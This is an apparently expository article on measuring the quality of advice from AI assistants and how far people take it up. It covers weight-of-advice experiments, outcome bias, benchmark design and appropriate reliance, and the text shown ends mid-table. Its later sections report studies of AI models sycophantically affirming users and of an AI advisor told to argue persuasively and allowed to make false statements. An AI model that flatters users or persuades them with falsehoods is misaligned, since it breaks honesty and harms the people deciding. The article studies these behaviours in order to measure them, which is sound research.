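# Measuring the quality of moral and practical advice given by AI assistants

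## How people take advice and how researchers measure it

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are programs that answer questions in ordinary language. People ask them for facts and also for advice, such as whether to see a doctor about a rash, whether to take a job, or how to tell a friend something unwelcome. Advice here means a recommendation about what someone should do, or information offered to help them decide, where the decision stays with them. To judge an assistant as an advisor, an evaluator has to measure whether the advice was right for the person who asked, and how far that person's judgment or action moved towards it, which psychologists call uptake. These have to be measured separately because people sometimes follow bad advice and ignore good advice.

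*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey from February, found that about half of US adults use chatbots, roughly a quarter use them daily, and one in ten use them for emotional support. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), a Pew survey from June, found that 34% of adults use chatbots for some health purpose, with 25% using them to work out what is causing their symptoms and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Of those who use chatbots for health, 95% called the information at least somewhat helpful, though a person can find an answer helpful without knowing whether it is correct.

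The shares are higher among people who already use language models, the technology behind these assistants. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), a May poll from Elon University, found that 43% of users turn to the models for major decisions. A model had played a part in managing a medical condition for 49% of users, in a career change for 34% and in a major financial decision for 29%. Some 73% follow AI recommendations at least sometimes.

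The companies' own records also show that people ask AI assistants for advice. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) lists practical guidance among the leading uses of ChatGPT, which has more than a billion users. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that about 6% of a large sample of conversations sought personal guidance, three quarters of them about health, careers, relationships or money. This count is narrow because Anthropic included only people asking what they themselves should do and left out requests for objective information, which can also inform a decision.

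Unlike the answer to a factual question, good advice depends on who is asking. Whether someone should use an inheritance to pay off a mortgage or buy shares, for example, depends on how soon they will need the money, what they want it for and how badly they would take a loss. An assistant that knows none of this can get every fact right and still advise badly. Good advice also helps only if the person acts on it, so researchers have put a good deal of work into measuring how people respond to advice.

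### The judge-advisor experiment

Most research on how people take advice uses the judge-advisor system, a design that Janet Sniezek and Timothy Buckley described in 1995. The "judge" is the person who has to decide. The judge first estimates some quantity alone, then sees an advisor's estimate of the same quantity, and finally gives a second estimate, free to use the advice or ignore it.

In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) ran a typical version with 30 students and fifteen questions about the dates of historical events. One question was when the Suez Canal opened. A student who had answered 1905 would see that answer again, next to the 1830 of "advisor K", and then type a final date. A computer drew each piece of advice at random from the answers of 50 earlier participants. The students did not learn the correct dates during the experiment. Yaniv paid a small bonus for each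 final answer that was more accurate than average, so the students had a reason to use the advice well.

The standard measure of uptake in these experiments is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advisor's estimate that the judge moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone expects a repair to cost 60 dollars, hears 100 from an advisor and settles on 72. They have moved 12 of the 40 dollars between the two estimates, so the weight of the advice is 12/40 = 0.3. A weight of 0 means they ignored the advice, 1 means they adopted it, and 0.5 means they settled halfway between the two estimates.

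Yaniv's students gave the advice an average weight of 0.27, and 28 of the 30 averaged less than 0.5. Psychologists call this tendency to favour one's own opinion egocentric discounting, or just the discounting of advice. The students had no good grounds for favouring themselves so heavily, since their first answers were off by 56 years on average and the advisors' were off by 50. Even though they discounted the advice, it reduced their average error to 45 years.

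### How much weight advice deserves

We can only say that people give advice too little weight if we know how much weight they should give it. The Suez example shows why that weight is usually more than zero. The two guesses, 1905 and 1830, are each more than 35 years off, but they fall on opposite sides of the correct year, 1869, and their midpoint, 1867.5, is off by only a year and a half. Two people's errors rarely cancel this closely, but independent errors partly cancel over many questions, and a little algebra gives the weight that makes them cancel most.

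Assume that both the judge's and the advisor's estimates are unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero over many questions, and that the errors are independent of each other. Let σ_J² be the variance of the judge's errors (their average squared size) and σ_A² the variance of the advisor's. If the judge puts weight w on the advice, the final estimate is (1 − w) times the judge's own estimate plus w times the advisor's, and its error variance is

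V(w) = (1 − w)²σ_J² + w²σ_A²

Independence is what keeps a third term, for errors the two have in common, out of this expression. The variance is smallest where its slope is zero:

−2(1 − w)σ_J² + 2wσ_A² = 0, which gives w = σ_J² / (σ_J² + σ_A²)

So the best weight on the advice is the judge's own error variance divided by the sum of both. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, arrive at the same formula by asking which true value would make the two estimates most probable. Equal skill gives 0.5. If the judge's errors have a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 20 and the advisor's have one of 10, the best weight is 400 / (400 + 100) = 0.8. Other weights give these results for the same pair:

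| Weight on the advice | Error variance of the final estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore it) | 400 | 20.0 |
| 0.39 | 164 | 12.8 |
| 0.5 | 125 | 11.2 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 8.9 |
| 1 (adopt it) | 100 | 10.0 |

Even when the advisor is twice as precise, a judge does slightly worse by adopting the advice outright than by mixing in some of their own estimate, which still carries information. Raising the weight on the advice from 0 to 0.39 takes more than 7 points off the typical error, and raising it further to 0.8 takes off about 4 more. Yaniv found a similar pattern, with most of the improvement coming from hearing a second opinion at all. From the true dates, Yaniv calculated that the best average weight was 0.44, and that if every student had given the advice 0.17 more weight, accuracy would have improved by only 3 to 6%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

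Real judges do not know the two variances and have to guess. Bednarik and Schultze calculated how wrong guesses affect accuracy. If the judge in the same pair overrates their own relative ability threefold (in terms of variances), they will give the advice a weight of 0.57 instead of 0.8. Their typical error will be 10.3, which is smaller than the error from averaging the two estimates equally but slightly larger than the error from adopting the advisor's estimate. A large misjudgment of relative ability can therefore cancel the benefit of careful weighting.

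The assumptions matter more than the arithmetic, I think most researchers in this field would agree, and independence is the fragile one.

If the judge and advisor both got the same wrong figure from the same source, their errors go in the same direction, and no weighting of their two estimates will remove them. This may happen when someone forms a first opinion from web pages that the assistant was also trained on.

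### How much people discount advice, and why

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 independent datasets covering 17,296 people. The average weight of advice was 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42). The true figure may be lower, because their checks suggested that some studies with low weights were never published.

The experimenters' description of the advisor best predicted how much weight people gave the advice. People moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the description suggested a low-quality advisor, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested an expert or otherwise reliable one. The difference between low and neutral is uncertain, because Bailey and colleagues find it significant in their statistical model but treat the two as equal in their discussion. Age, gender and national culture made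 no detectable difference, but the kind of question did. When people knew nothing special about the advisor, they moved 35% of the way on questions with one correct answer and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones, where the quality of advice is hardest to check.

Bailey and colleagues also conclude that only the perceived accuracy of the advisor, and not the actual accuracy of the advice, had an independent effect, but their analysis is too limited to support this. Actual accuracy did predict uptake when examined alone, and they left it out of the combined model because they could code it for only 35% of their measurements. In one of Yaniv's experiments, half the advice pointed towards the truth and half away from it, and judges gave somewhat more weight to the helpful half. People therefore have some sense of which advice is right, but an advisor's label also influences them, and the formula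 shows how a wrong label can make their estimates worse. If the judge's errors again have a standard deviation of 20 but the advisor's have one of 40, the best weight for the advice is 0.2. A judge who mistakes this advisor for an expert and moves the usual 48% towards the advice ends up with a typical error of 21.8, compared with 20 without the advice.

Yaniv's explanation for why people discount advice is that they know their own reasons but cannot see the advisor's. A student who half remembers a lesson about the canal has some basis for their own estimate, but sees only the advisor's answer, "1830". This explanation fits the finding that students who knew more gave advice less weight (0.20, against 0.33 for those who knew less), since they had more reasons to recall. But the best-weight formula predicts the same pattern for a perfectly rational judge, because a judge who knows more has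 a smaller variance, so the finding does not distinguish between the two explanations. If Yaniv is right, people may discount advice from AI assistants less because the assistants give many reasons, whether or not those reasons are good.

Yaniv considered and rejected two other explanations for why people discount advice. One was that people generally believe they are better than others, and the other was that they are committed to their earlier answer. The first does not readily explain why the less knowledgeable students relied more on the advice. Another proposal is that people give more weight to the harm an unknown advisor might do than to the help they might give, and that they treat a mediocre advisor much like a bad one.

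Jaquiery, in *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, an Oxford thesis chapter, doubts that discounting advice is a mistake. Outside the laboratory some advisors are careless and some have something to sell, so favouring one's own opinion may be sensible caution that people carry into experiments where they don't need it. Jaquiery tested part of this idea with two advisors whose advice came from the same random process. Participants heard that one would always give the best advice it could and that the other might sometimes mislead them. Even when they rated a piece of advice as honest, they gave it a weight of 0.67 from the first advisor and 0.48 from the second. Only 15 of the 20 participants remained in this comparison after exclusions. The result shows that suspicion lowers uptake, but not that it explains ordinary discounting. It also shows that discounting is not fixed, since people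 gave well over half the weight to advice from an advisor they had reason to trust.

People sometimes give a computer's advice less weight than the same advice from a person, which is called algorithm aversion, and sometimes give it more, which is called algorithm appreciation. The advisors in Yaniv's experiments were other students, so averages from such experiments are not a reliable guide to how people will weigh advice from AI assistants.

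### What the weight of advice leaves out

An average weight of 0.3 can arise when ten people each move 30% of the way, or when three adopt the advice fully and seven ignore it. The difference matters to an evaluator worried about dangerous advice. In Yaniv's first experiment, the average was 0.27, but the weight was 0.7 or more in 22% of individual answers. *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, reanalysed more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies using a model in which judges first decline the advice, adopt it or compromise, and those who compromise then decide how far to move. Compromise was the most common response overall and full adoption was fairly rare, but the studies varied greatly, and in some, more people declined than compromised. Researchers can easily report the three shares alongside the average, which would distinguish such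 cases.

Advice can also affect people without changing their estimate. In *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015) ran six experiments and found that people often kept their first estimate when the advice was close to it, but became more confident in it. The closer the advice, the more their confidence rose. The formula gives this advice a weight of zero if the estimate doesn't change. If the advice exactly matches the first estimate, the weight is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. Such agreement can still matter a great deal in practice, since a man who thinks a lump is probably nothing may cancel his doctor's appointment if an assistant tells him the same.

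Researchers also usually record a zero when a judge reacts against the advice and moves away from it, as if the judge had ignored it. Bailey and colleagues point out that this biases average uptake upwards. The bias is small in date-guessing, where Yaniv's participants gave final answers between their first estimate and the advice over 95% of the time, but it could be larger on questions where people have strong feelings. Few of the pooled studies recorded the advisor's confidence, which also affects what advice people accept.

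Some advice is not numerical. "Should I leave him?" has no midpoint between the person's first answer and the advice, and Bailey and colleagues did not cover choices between different kinds of option. Researchers can still count how many people switch to the recommended choice, or ask people before and after the advice how likely they are to act. Both methods require the person's first answer, which ordinary conversations with an assistant seldom contain. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind.

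The formula's largest omission is the true value, since it uses only the first estimate, the advice and the final estimate. Someone who moves from 60 to 72 after being advised 100 scores 0.3 whether the right answer is 100 or 40. A high weight of advice may therefore mean that people recognise a good advisor or that they accept advice regardless of its quality. To tell these apart, experimenters have to decide what counts as right for the question and then vary whether the advice is right, as some now do in repeated conversations with AI advisors.

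## Deciding what counts as good advice and choosing test cases

Before an evaluator can test whether people follow good advice more than bad, they have to settle which advice is good. Sometimes there is a correct answer, such as whether two medicines interact dangerously or whether a car seats seven. Most requests for advice involve a few facts of this kind, but the recommendation itself rarely has one right answer. To judge the recommendation, an evaluator can ask which option had the best expected result for the user's own aims, given what was known at the time. They can also compare the advice with expert best practice, or ask the user later whether they are glad of it.

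These standards can lead to different answers in the same case. Suppose a woman has 6,000 dollars in savings, earning 4% interest, and owes 6,000 dollars on a loan at 22%. She asks an assistant whether to pay off the loan. If only interest matters, she should pay it off and save about 1,080 dollars over a year. A financial adviser who believes in keeping a reserve might tell her to hold back 2,000 dollars and pay off the rest. But she has also mentioned that her employer is about to lay off a fifth of its staff, and that if she lost her job she would need all her savings to keep her flat. She puts the cost of losing the flat at 8,000 dollars. If her own risk of being laid off is one in five, spending the savings carries an expected loss of 0.2 × 8,000 = 1,600 dollars, more than the interest she would save, so keeping all the cash serves her aims better. She will probably keep her job, though,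 and a year later she may blame the advice for costing her 1,080 dollars unnecessarily.

Judging advice by its expected result for the user's aims seems the best default, because it accounts for the facts, the risks and what the person cares about. It is also the hardest standard to apply, because people seldom say how likely they think each outcome is or how much they would mind a loss. Evaluators therefore tend to use a looser standard. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (2026), which tests car recommendations, counts advice as good if it gets the facts about the product right, meets every requirement the user treats as fixed, and balances their other wishes reasonably, so several cars can qualify.

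Expert practice is easier to turn into a checklist. *HelpBench* (2026), a test of privacy, safety and security advice, has a language model mark each response yes or no against a list of criteria. One example in its instructions is a response that gives a user who is being scammed steps to prevent further losses. A checklist works well when nearly everyone in a situation should do the same thing, but less well for the woman with the loan, whose circumstances make the usual rule wrong. Experts in a subject also aren't necessarily good at advising on it. Scientific American's *Please Don't Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* describes experiments with a word-search game in which people coached by the top scorers did no better than people coached by low scorers.

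For everyday problems, there may be no agreed practice to consult. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), which compares AI and human answers to people seeking advice online, found no established, validated framework for judging everyday advice. The researchers had to write six statements of their own for expert raters, covering qualities such as clarity, effectiveness and how well the answer fitted the person.

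A user's later endorsement can reveal what no outsider could have known, such as whether a new city suited them. But it depends heavily on luck, and sometimes on who is able to respond. If 92 of 100 patients survive a risky operation and are glad they had it, a survey will find unanimous approval because the eight who died can't answer. On contested moral questions, people may also disagree about what the advice should aim to achieve.

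### Good decisions and bad luck

Advice to a woman to keep her cash is equally sound whether or not she later loses her job, because nobody knew which would happen when she asked. The psychologist Ward Edwards wrote, "A decision is therefore a bet", and a bet can be worth making even if it loses. People who know the result find this hard to remember.

*Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports the classic experiments. In the first, 20 students rated medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). One case concerned a 55-year-old man with chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when they read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the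 man had died. Across all the matched cases, the decision that turned out well scored 0.70 points higher. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no, but their ratings still showed the bias.

Because a death might make readers suspect that the physician had missed something, Baron and Hershey tried gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel, where there was nothing to miss. A man could take 200 dollars for certain or an 80% chance of 300, which is worth 240 on average. On a scale from −30 to 30, raters gave his decision to gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They also rated his decision to take the sure 200 dollars higher if the gamble would have lost (15.1) than if it would have won (9.3).

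The last experiment most closely resembles choosing an advisor. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students whether they would let another student choose between two decks of cards on their behalf, with a red card winning each of them 20 dollars. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the make-up of the other, the "mystery deck". In one version, the other student drew from the mystery deck first and then switched to the half-red one. After two wins, 13 people became more willing to let this student decide for them and one became less willing. After two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing. Yet the student who lost had made the better choices, because switching makes more sense after drawing a black card from an unknown deck than after drawing a red one.

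The first experiment had only twenty students, but the result has held up. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom read only one version and so could not copy an earlier rating. Ratings in the success and failure groups differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations (Cohen's d); psychologists usually call 0.8 large. Among people who said that outcomes should not count, the difference was still 0.64, though this estimate is rough (0.21 to 1.08).

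Baron and Hershey cite older experiments suggesting that outcome bias also affects how people judge their own past decisions, though they did not test this themselves. This is a reason to distrust people's later endorsement of advice they received, and to have graders score advice before they learn how things turned out.

Baron and Hershey explain that a bad outcome can be evidence about the quality of a decision when the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew. For example, a hospital reviewing a patient's death may not know what the surgeon had been told. This reason for considering outcomes is often weaker with an AI assistant, because the transcript records what the user said and the evaluator can judge the advice against it directly.

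Results also become informative when there are many of them. Suppose one assistant's advice turns out well 70% of the time and another's 55% of the time. An evaluator who sees one good result, without knowing which assistant produced it, should put the probability that it came from the better one at 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.55) = 0.56, barely above 50%. The evaluator would need about 160 cases from each assistant to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance, so trials that follow users over time have to be large.

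### Finding real requests and leaving things out

Test cases should resemble what people ask. Researchers can sample them from chat logs, but they need a rule for recognising requests for advice. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026) uses a language model to classify whether the user's first message seeks help with a real personal decision. This includes choosing between options, planning a trip and checking a decision already made, even if the user never mentions advice. It excludes coding tasks, role-play and factual questions with no personal stake.

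Any rule of this kind affects which conversations are included in the sample. Because the rule applies only to the opening message, it would probably exclude a conversation in which someone first asks about a drug's side effects and five messages later asks whether to stop taking it. Such requests may be among the riskier ones.

Chat logs are also private, so many evaluators start from public posts. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) used 2,700 posts about health and money from the discussion site Reddit. Language models picked out the posts that sought advice and condensed them into general questions. Two researchers then chose six questions for each of eight themes, such as debt. The team wanted questions that people in any circumstances might ask, and varied the circumstances separately. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice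 invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client might have a low income, poor health and little support.

Three AI models answered the questions without seeing the client profiles. Another model then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once with the client's profile. Adding the profile lowered the ratings for highly vulnerable clients from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"), while ratings for clients of low vulnerability stayed at 5 or rose slightly. Graders who know nothing about the user will therefore tend to overrate advice for the people it could hurt most.

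Kempermann and colleagues tested whether scores would improve if users supplied the missing facts themselves. They added up to five personal details to each question, chosen either by what users said they would disclose or by what the professionals thought most relevant, and the two lists largely overlapped. With the details added, scores for highly vulnerable clients rose to almost 4, still about a point below the rating for a generic user. No human experts checked the AI grader's scores, so the exact sizes of these gaps are doubtful, but the direction was the same for all three models and in both subjects.

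It would be unfair to blame an assistant for ignoring a fact it never received, but a good advisor would often have asked for it. An evaluator can test for this by removing a fact from the case. In the loan example, paying off the debt stops being the better choice once the chance of losing the job exceeds 1,080 / 8,000 = 13.5%, so job security can reverse the advice, while the woman's age might make no difference. The evaluator deletes the sentence about layoffs and has someone play the user and mention the layoffs if asked. An assistant gets credit for asking about her job or for saying that the answer depends on how secure her income is, but not for simply telling her to pay off the loan.

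Such a test also needs cases in which the user has already stated everything relevant. Otherwise, an assistant could score well by asking every user questions, even when it didn't need more information. Ordinary ratings may instead favor answers that don't ask questions. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) found that in one widely used set of human preferences, an answer's chance of being chosen was 7 percentage points higher if it gave direct advice rather than asking clarifying questions.

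*Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* goes further and deletes the user's entire request, leaving the model only the list of products to choose from. If the model picks the same car with and without the request, the request may have had little to do with the choice. The choice could still be good, so the researchers say that judging quality also requires checking the product facts.

### Comparing AI advice with human advice

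A score for an AI assistant is easier to interpret beside a score for the person's alternative, which might be a professional, a friend, a search engine or no advice at all. The choice of alternative matters because an assistant could easily be worse than a good doctor but better than no advice.

Many studies take human advice from Reddit because it has a huge number of real questions, along with people's answers and votes on them. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes one collection, Stanford Human Preferences, with 385,000 comparisons from 18 subreddits, each between two comments on the same post. The later comment counts as the better answer if it has the higher score, presumably because it got more votes in less time.

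Those votes come from onlookers, most of whom will never try the advice. Movva and colleagues found that, controlling for length, a comment's chance of winning was 10 points higher if it offered anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance the person could act on, and 8 points higher if it gave a definitive, unqualified answer. Reddit users also favoured flippant jokes and a critical stance, both of which raters in some other datasets disliked. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* also warns that community answers are not guaranteed to be good recommendations.

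The choice matters most in research on sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users even when that is untrue or bad for them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 11 AI models with people. On general requests for advice, people affirmed what the asker had done or planned 39% of the time, and the models did this much more often. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a subreddit where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. The vote had gone against the poster in every case, but the models affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of them.

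The 0% results from how the researchers selected the posts, so it doesn't measure how often people affirm each other in general. It is useful as a standard, with the community's vote treated as the right answer. Researchers disagree about whether Reddit is a fair sample of human advice. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, object that Reddit's norm is to be argumentative, which would make any AI model look agreeable by comparison. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the community has its own norms and biases, but report that their result held when they used online crowdworkers' judgments instead.

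### One question or a whole conversation

Maier and colleagues compared AI and human advisors who had the same task and talked to people live. Each participant entered a lottery for a real £97 prize and decided how much of it to keep and how much to give to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity. The experimenters randomly assigned participants to discuss the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, discuss it with another participant, or decide without advice. They truthfully told participants which kind of advisor they would have. After exclusions, the experiment had 572 people, about 150 of whom served as the human advisors.

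| | AI advisor | Human advisor | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average donation | £25.8 | £28.3 | £30.4 |
| 95% confidence interval | £21.9 to £29.7 | £24.5 to £32.2 | £26.2 to £34.5 |
| Advisor suggested an amount | 63.9% | 33.3% | – |
| Average amount suggested | £36.7 | £35.9 | – |
| Advisor affirmed the person's choice | 87% | 47% | – |

People rated the quality of the AI advice 0.89 standard deviations above that of the human advice, and found the AI advisor more rational, trustworthy and convincing by similar margins. The AI wrote about 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for the human advisors, and more often gave facts about the charity and reasons for its suggestions. People also reported that the AI had changed their minds slightly more than the human advisors had. But donations did not differ significantly between any two of the three groups.

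The experiment by Maier and colleagues gives weak to moderate evidence that the advice made no difference to donations. They calculated Bayes factors, which here show how many times more probable the data are if two groups do not differ than if they do. The factor was 2.4 for AI advice against no advice, 5.2 for AI against human advice, and 5.9 for human advice against none. By the usual convention, values below 3 are weak evidence and values from 3 to 10 are moderate. The evidence is therefore weakest for AI advice against no advice, the comparison that matters most for judging the effect of AI advice. From the published figures, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about £10 less with AI advice to about £1 more. The experiment cannot rule out a drop of £10, which would be a third of the average donation in the group without advice.

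The human baseline also has weaknesses. The advisors were untrained strangers with little reason to make an effort, so the large gap in ratings may not carry over to a close friend or a professional. Only 64% of the people they advised believed their advisor was human, although the donation result was the same among those who did. The AI advisors affirmed people's choices far more often than the human advisors did, as Cheng and colleagues would have predicted, so the difference in sycophancy does not depend on Reddit data. It may depend on the subject, since there is little wrong with keeping part of a lottery prize.

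Maier and colleagues also gave the model the donation decision without a conversation. It gave the full £97 to charity in 20 of 20 trials, both when prompted as a participant and when prompted as an advisor. In conversation, its suggestions averaged £36.7, almost the same as the human advisors'. Because it gave £97 even when prompted as an advisor, the role alone cannot explain the lower suggestions. Maier and colleagues conclude that the model came to resemble its users by accommodating their point of view.

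An evaluator who asked only the direct question would have predicted that the model urges people to give everything away, and would have been wrong by about £60. The error could just as easily go the other way if a model gives sound answers on a test but softens them once a user makes their wishes known. Single questions are still cheap and easy to repeat, and they suit cases where the question contains all the relevant facts and the answer can be checked. For personal decisions, an evaluator can run a sample of cases both as single questions and as conversations with people who have a preference of their own, and rely on single questions only where the advice comes out the same.

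## Testing whether users follow correct advice more than wrong advice

An evaluator with questions that have known answers can test whether users tell good advice from bad. They can use the judge-advisor design, in which users answer a question, receive advice, and then answer again, and give some users correct advice and others wrong advice. The truth advantage is how much more often users follow correct advice than wrong advice. If 60% of users given correct advice switch to it and 20% of users given wrong advice switch to it, the truth advantage is 40 percentage points. If the truth advantage is zero, users are as likely to follow the assistant when it is wrong as when it is right.

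The first answer matters because someone who ends up agreeing with the assistant may have agreed all along. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore count only cases in which the advice contradicts the user's first answer. On a question with two options, either the user or the assistant must then be right, which leaves four outcomes:

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Outcome |
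|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

Schemmer and colleagues turn these into two rates. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that users correct after hearing right advice. Relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that users keep after hearing wrong advice. A user who always followed right advice and always set wrong advice aside would score 1 on both. On two-option questions, users who don't keep their right answer must have followed the wrong advice, so

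truth advantage = relative AI reliance − (1 − relative self-reliance)

Either rate can be misleading on its own. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI model that was wrong half the time. People followed right advice 30% of the time and wrong advice 28% of the time, a truth advantage of less than 2 points. They mostly kept their first answers, so their relative self-reliance of 72% is weak evidence that they could recognise wrong advice, though the study took it as a sign that they could. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its verdict, people followed right advice 39% of the time and wrong advice 31% of the time, a truth advantage of 8 points. Each figure has a standard error of about 3 points, so the improvement could be chance.

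Other experiments with explanations show why an evaluator needs both rates. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples raised relative AI reliance but lowered relative self-reliance. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2 to 4 percentage points, but found no sign that the explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice. If advice is usually right, people can make more appropriate decisions by accepting more of it.

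Researchers do not yet agree on what to report. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance in some form. Ten reported relative AI reliance, eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people switched answers. Agreement and switching rates measure how often people follow advice, but not whether the advice was right.

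### Two assistants compared

A large truth advantage may not lead users to more correct answers. Suppose an evaluator tests two assistants on two-option questions where the user and the assistant first disagree. Users follow assistant A 80% of the time when it is right and 70% when it is wrong, while they follow assistant B 60% of the time when it is right and 20% when it is wrong. Users follow A more often, but its truth advantage is only 10 points, compared with 40 for B.

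If p is the share of these disagreements in which the assistant is right, users finish with the correct answer when they follow right advice or reject wrong advice:

- with A: 0.8p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.5p
- with B: 0.6p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.8 − 0.2p

The two are equal when 0.7p = 0.5, so p = 5/7, or about 71%.

| Assistant right in | A's users correct | B's users correct | Correct if users always followed |
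|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of disagreements | 55% | 70% | 50% |
| 71% (five sevenths) | 66% | 66% | 71% |
| 90% | 75% | 62% | 90% |

When both assistants are right in half of disagreements, B's users do much better. Once both are right in more than five sevenths of disagreements, A's users do better, because B's users reject so much correct advice. An evaluator who reported only one measure would choose the same assistant however often the advice was right, either A based on uptake or B based on the truth advantage.

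The last column shows that A's users do better than B's only where both groups would do even better by adopting every piece of advice. Schemmer and colleagues use the term "appropriate reliance" only for cases in which a user with advice does better than both the user alone and the AI alone. B's users meet that standard when the assistant is right in 25% to 67% of disagreements, and A's users only when it is right in 47% to 60%.

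The value of p is usually lower than the assistant's overall accuracy, because a competent user will agree with much of its correct advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on subjects from skin cancer to faked videos. The AI systems were right in 77% of all cases but only about 62% of disagreements, as calculated from the published figures. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong, a truth advantage of 14 points. They ended up correct in about 52% of disagreements, whereas always adopting the AI's answer would have made them correct in about 62%.

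Berger and colleagues compared this with asking another person, who had not seen the AI's answer, to break the tie. The tiebreakers sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right and 53% of the cases where it was wrong. Their truth advantage was only slightly larger, at 18 points, but they were correct about 62% of the time, mostly because they sided with the AI more often.

### Separating willingness from discernment

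Berger and colleagues analyse such results with signal detection theory, a method that separates how well people tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), which tests people's ability to spot themes in text, gives the usual formulas. If H is the rate of correct acceptances and F the rate of mistaken ones, then

sensitivity d′ = Z(H) − Z(F), and criterion c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

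where Z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means better discernment, and a negative c means a leaning towards acceptance. In the example, A's users have a d′ of 0.32 and a c of −0.68, while B's have a d′ of 1.09 and a c of 0.29. B's users are more discerning and somewhat reluctant to accept advice.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate the same two things by how much each worsens the user's decisions. They were responding to a contradiction in earlier research. When people with AI advice do worse than the AI alone, they seem to have relied on it too little. Yet most of their errors often come from accepting wrong advice, which looks like relying on it too much.

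Guo and colleagues compare real users with an ideal user who follows the same amount of advice but chooses the best pieces. Suppose assistant A is right in 50 of 100 disagreements with its users. They follow 40 pieces of right advice and 35 of wrong advice, and finish with 55 correct answers. A perfectly informed user who had to follow 75 pieces would follow all 50 right ones and 25 wrong ones, and finish with 75 correct answers. So A's users lose 20 answers by choosing poorly which advice to follow and another 25 by following too much. B's users also lose 20 by choosing poorly, but only 10 by following too little. Unlike the user in this example, Guo and colleagues' ideal user knows only what the available information reveals, so in practice the losses can be smaller.

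A reanalysis of an experiment with law school admission questions confirmed the original researchers' conclusion that people accepted the AI's answers too often, but showed that this hurt their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from accepting its answers on the wrong questions. Telling these people to trust the AI less would therefore have helped much less than showing them where it was likely to fail.

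### Advisors with good and bad records

In most of these experiments, the advice was a label or a short explanation. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested advice given in conversation, by advisors whose earlier advice had been good or bad. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether a billiard ball or a copy of the Earth shrunk to the same size would be smoother. Participants got about half the questions right.

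They then discussed five of the questions with an AI advisor, for up to five minutes each. The researchers had told the advisor to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as possible and allowed it to make false statements. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant's first answer. The table gives the share of participants who adopted the advisor's answer in that final conversation. In Experiments 1, 2 and 4, the final advice was right for about half of the participants, and in Experiment 3 it was always wrong.

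| Experiment and advisor | Feedback | Right in first four | Half right | Wrong in first four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI conversation | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI conversation | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI conversation | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
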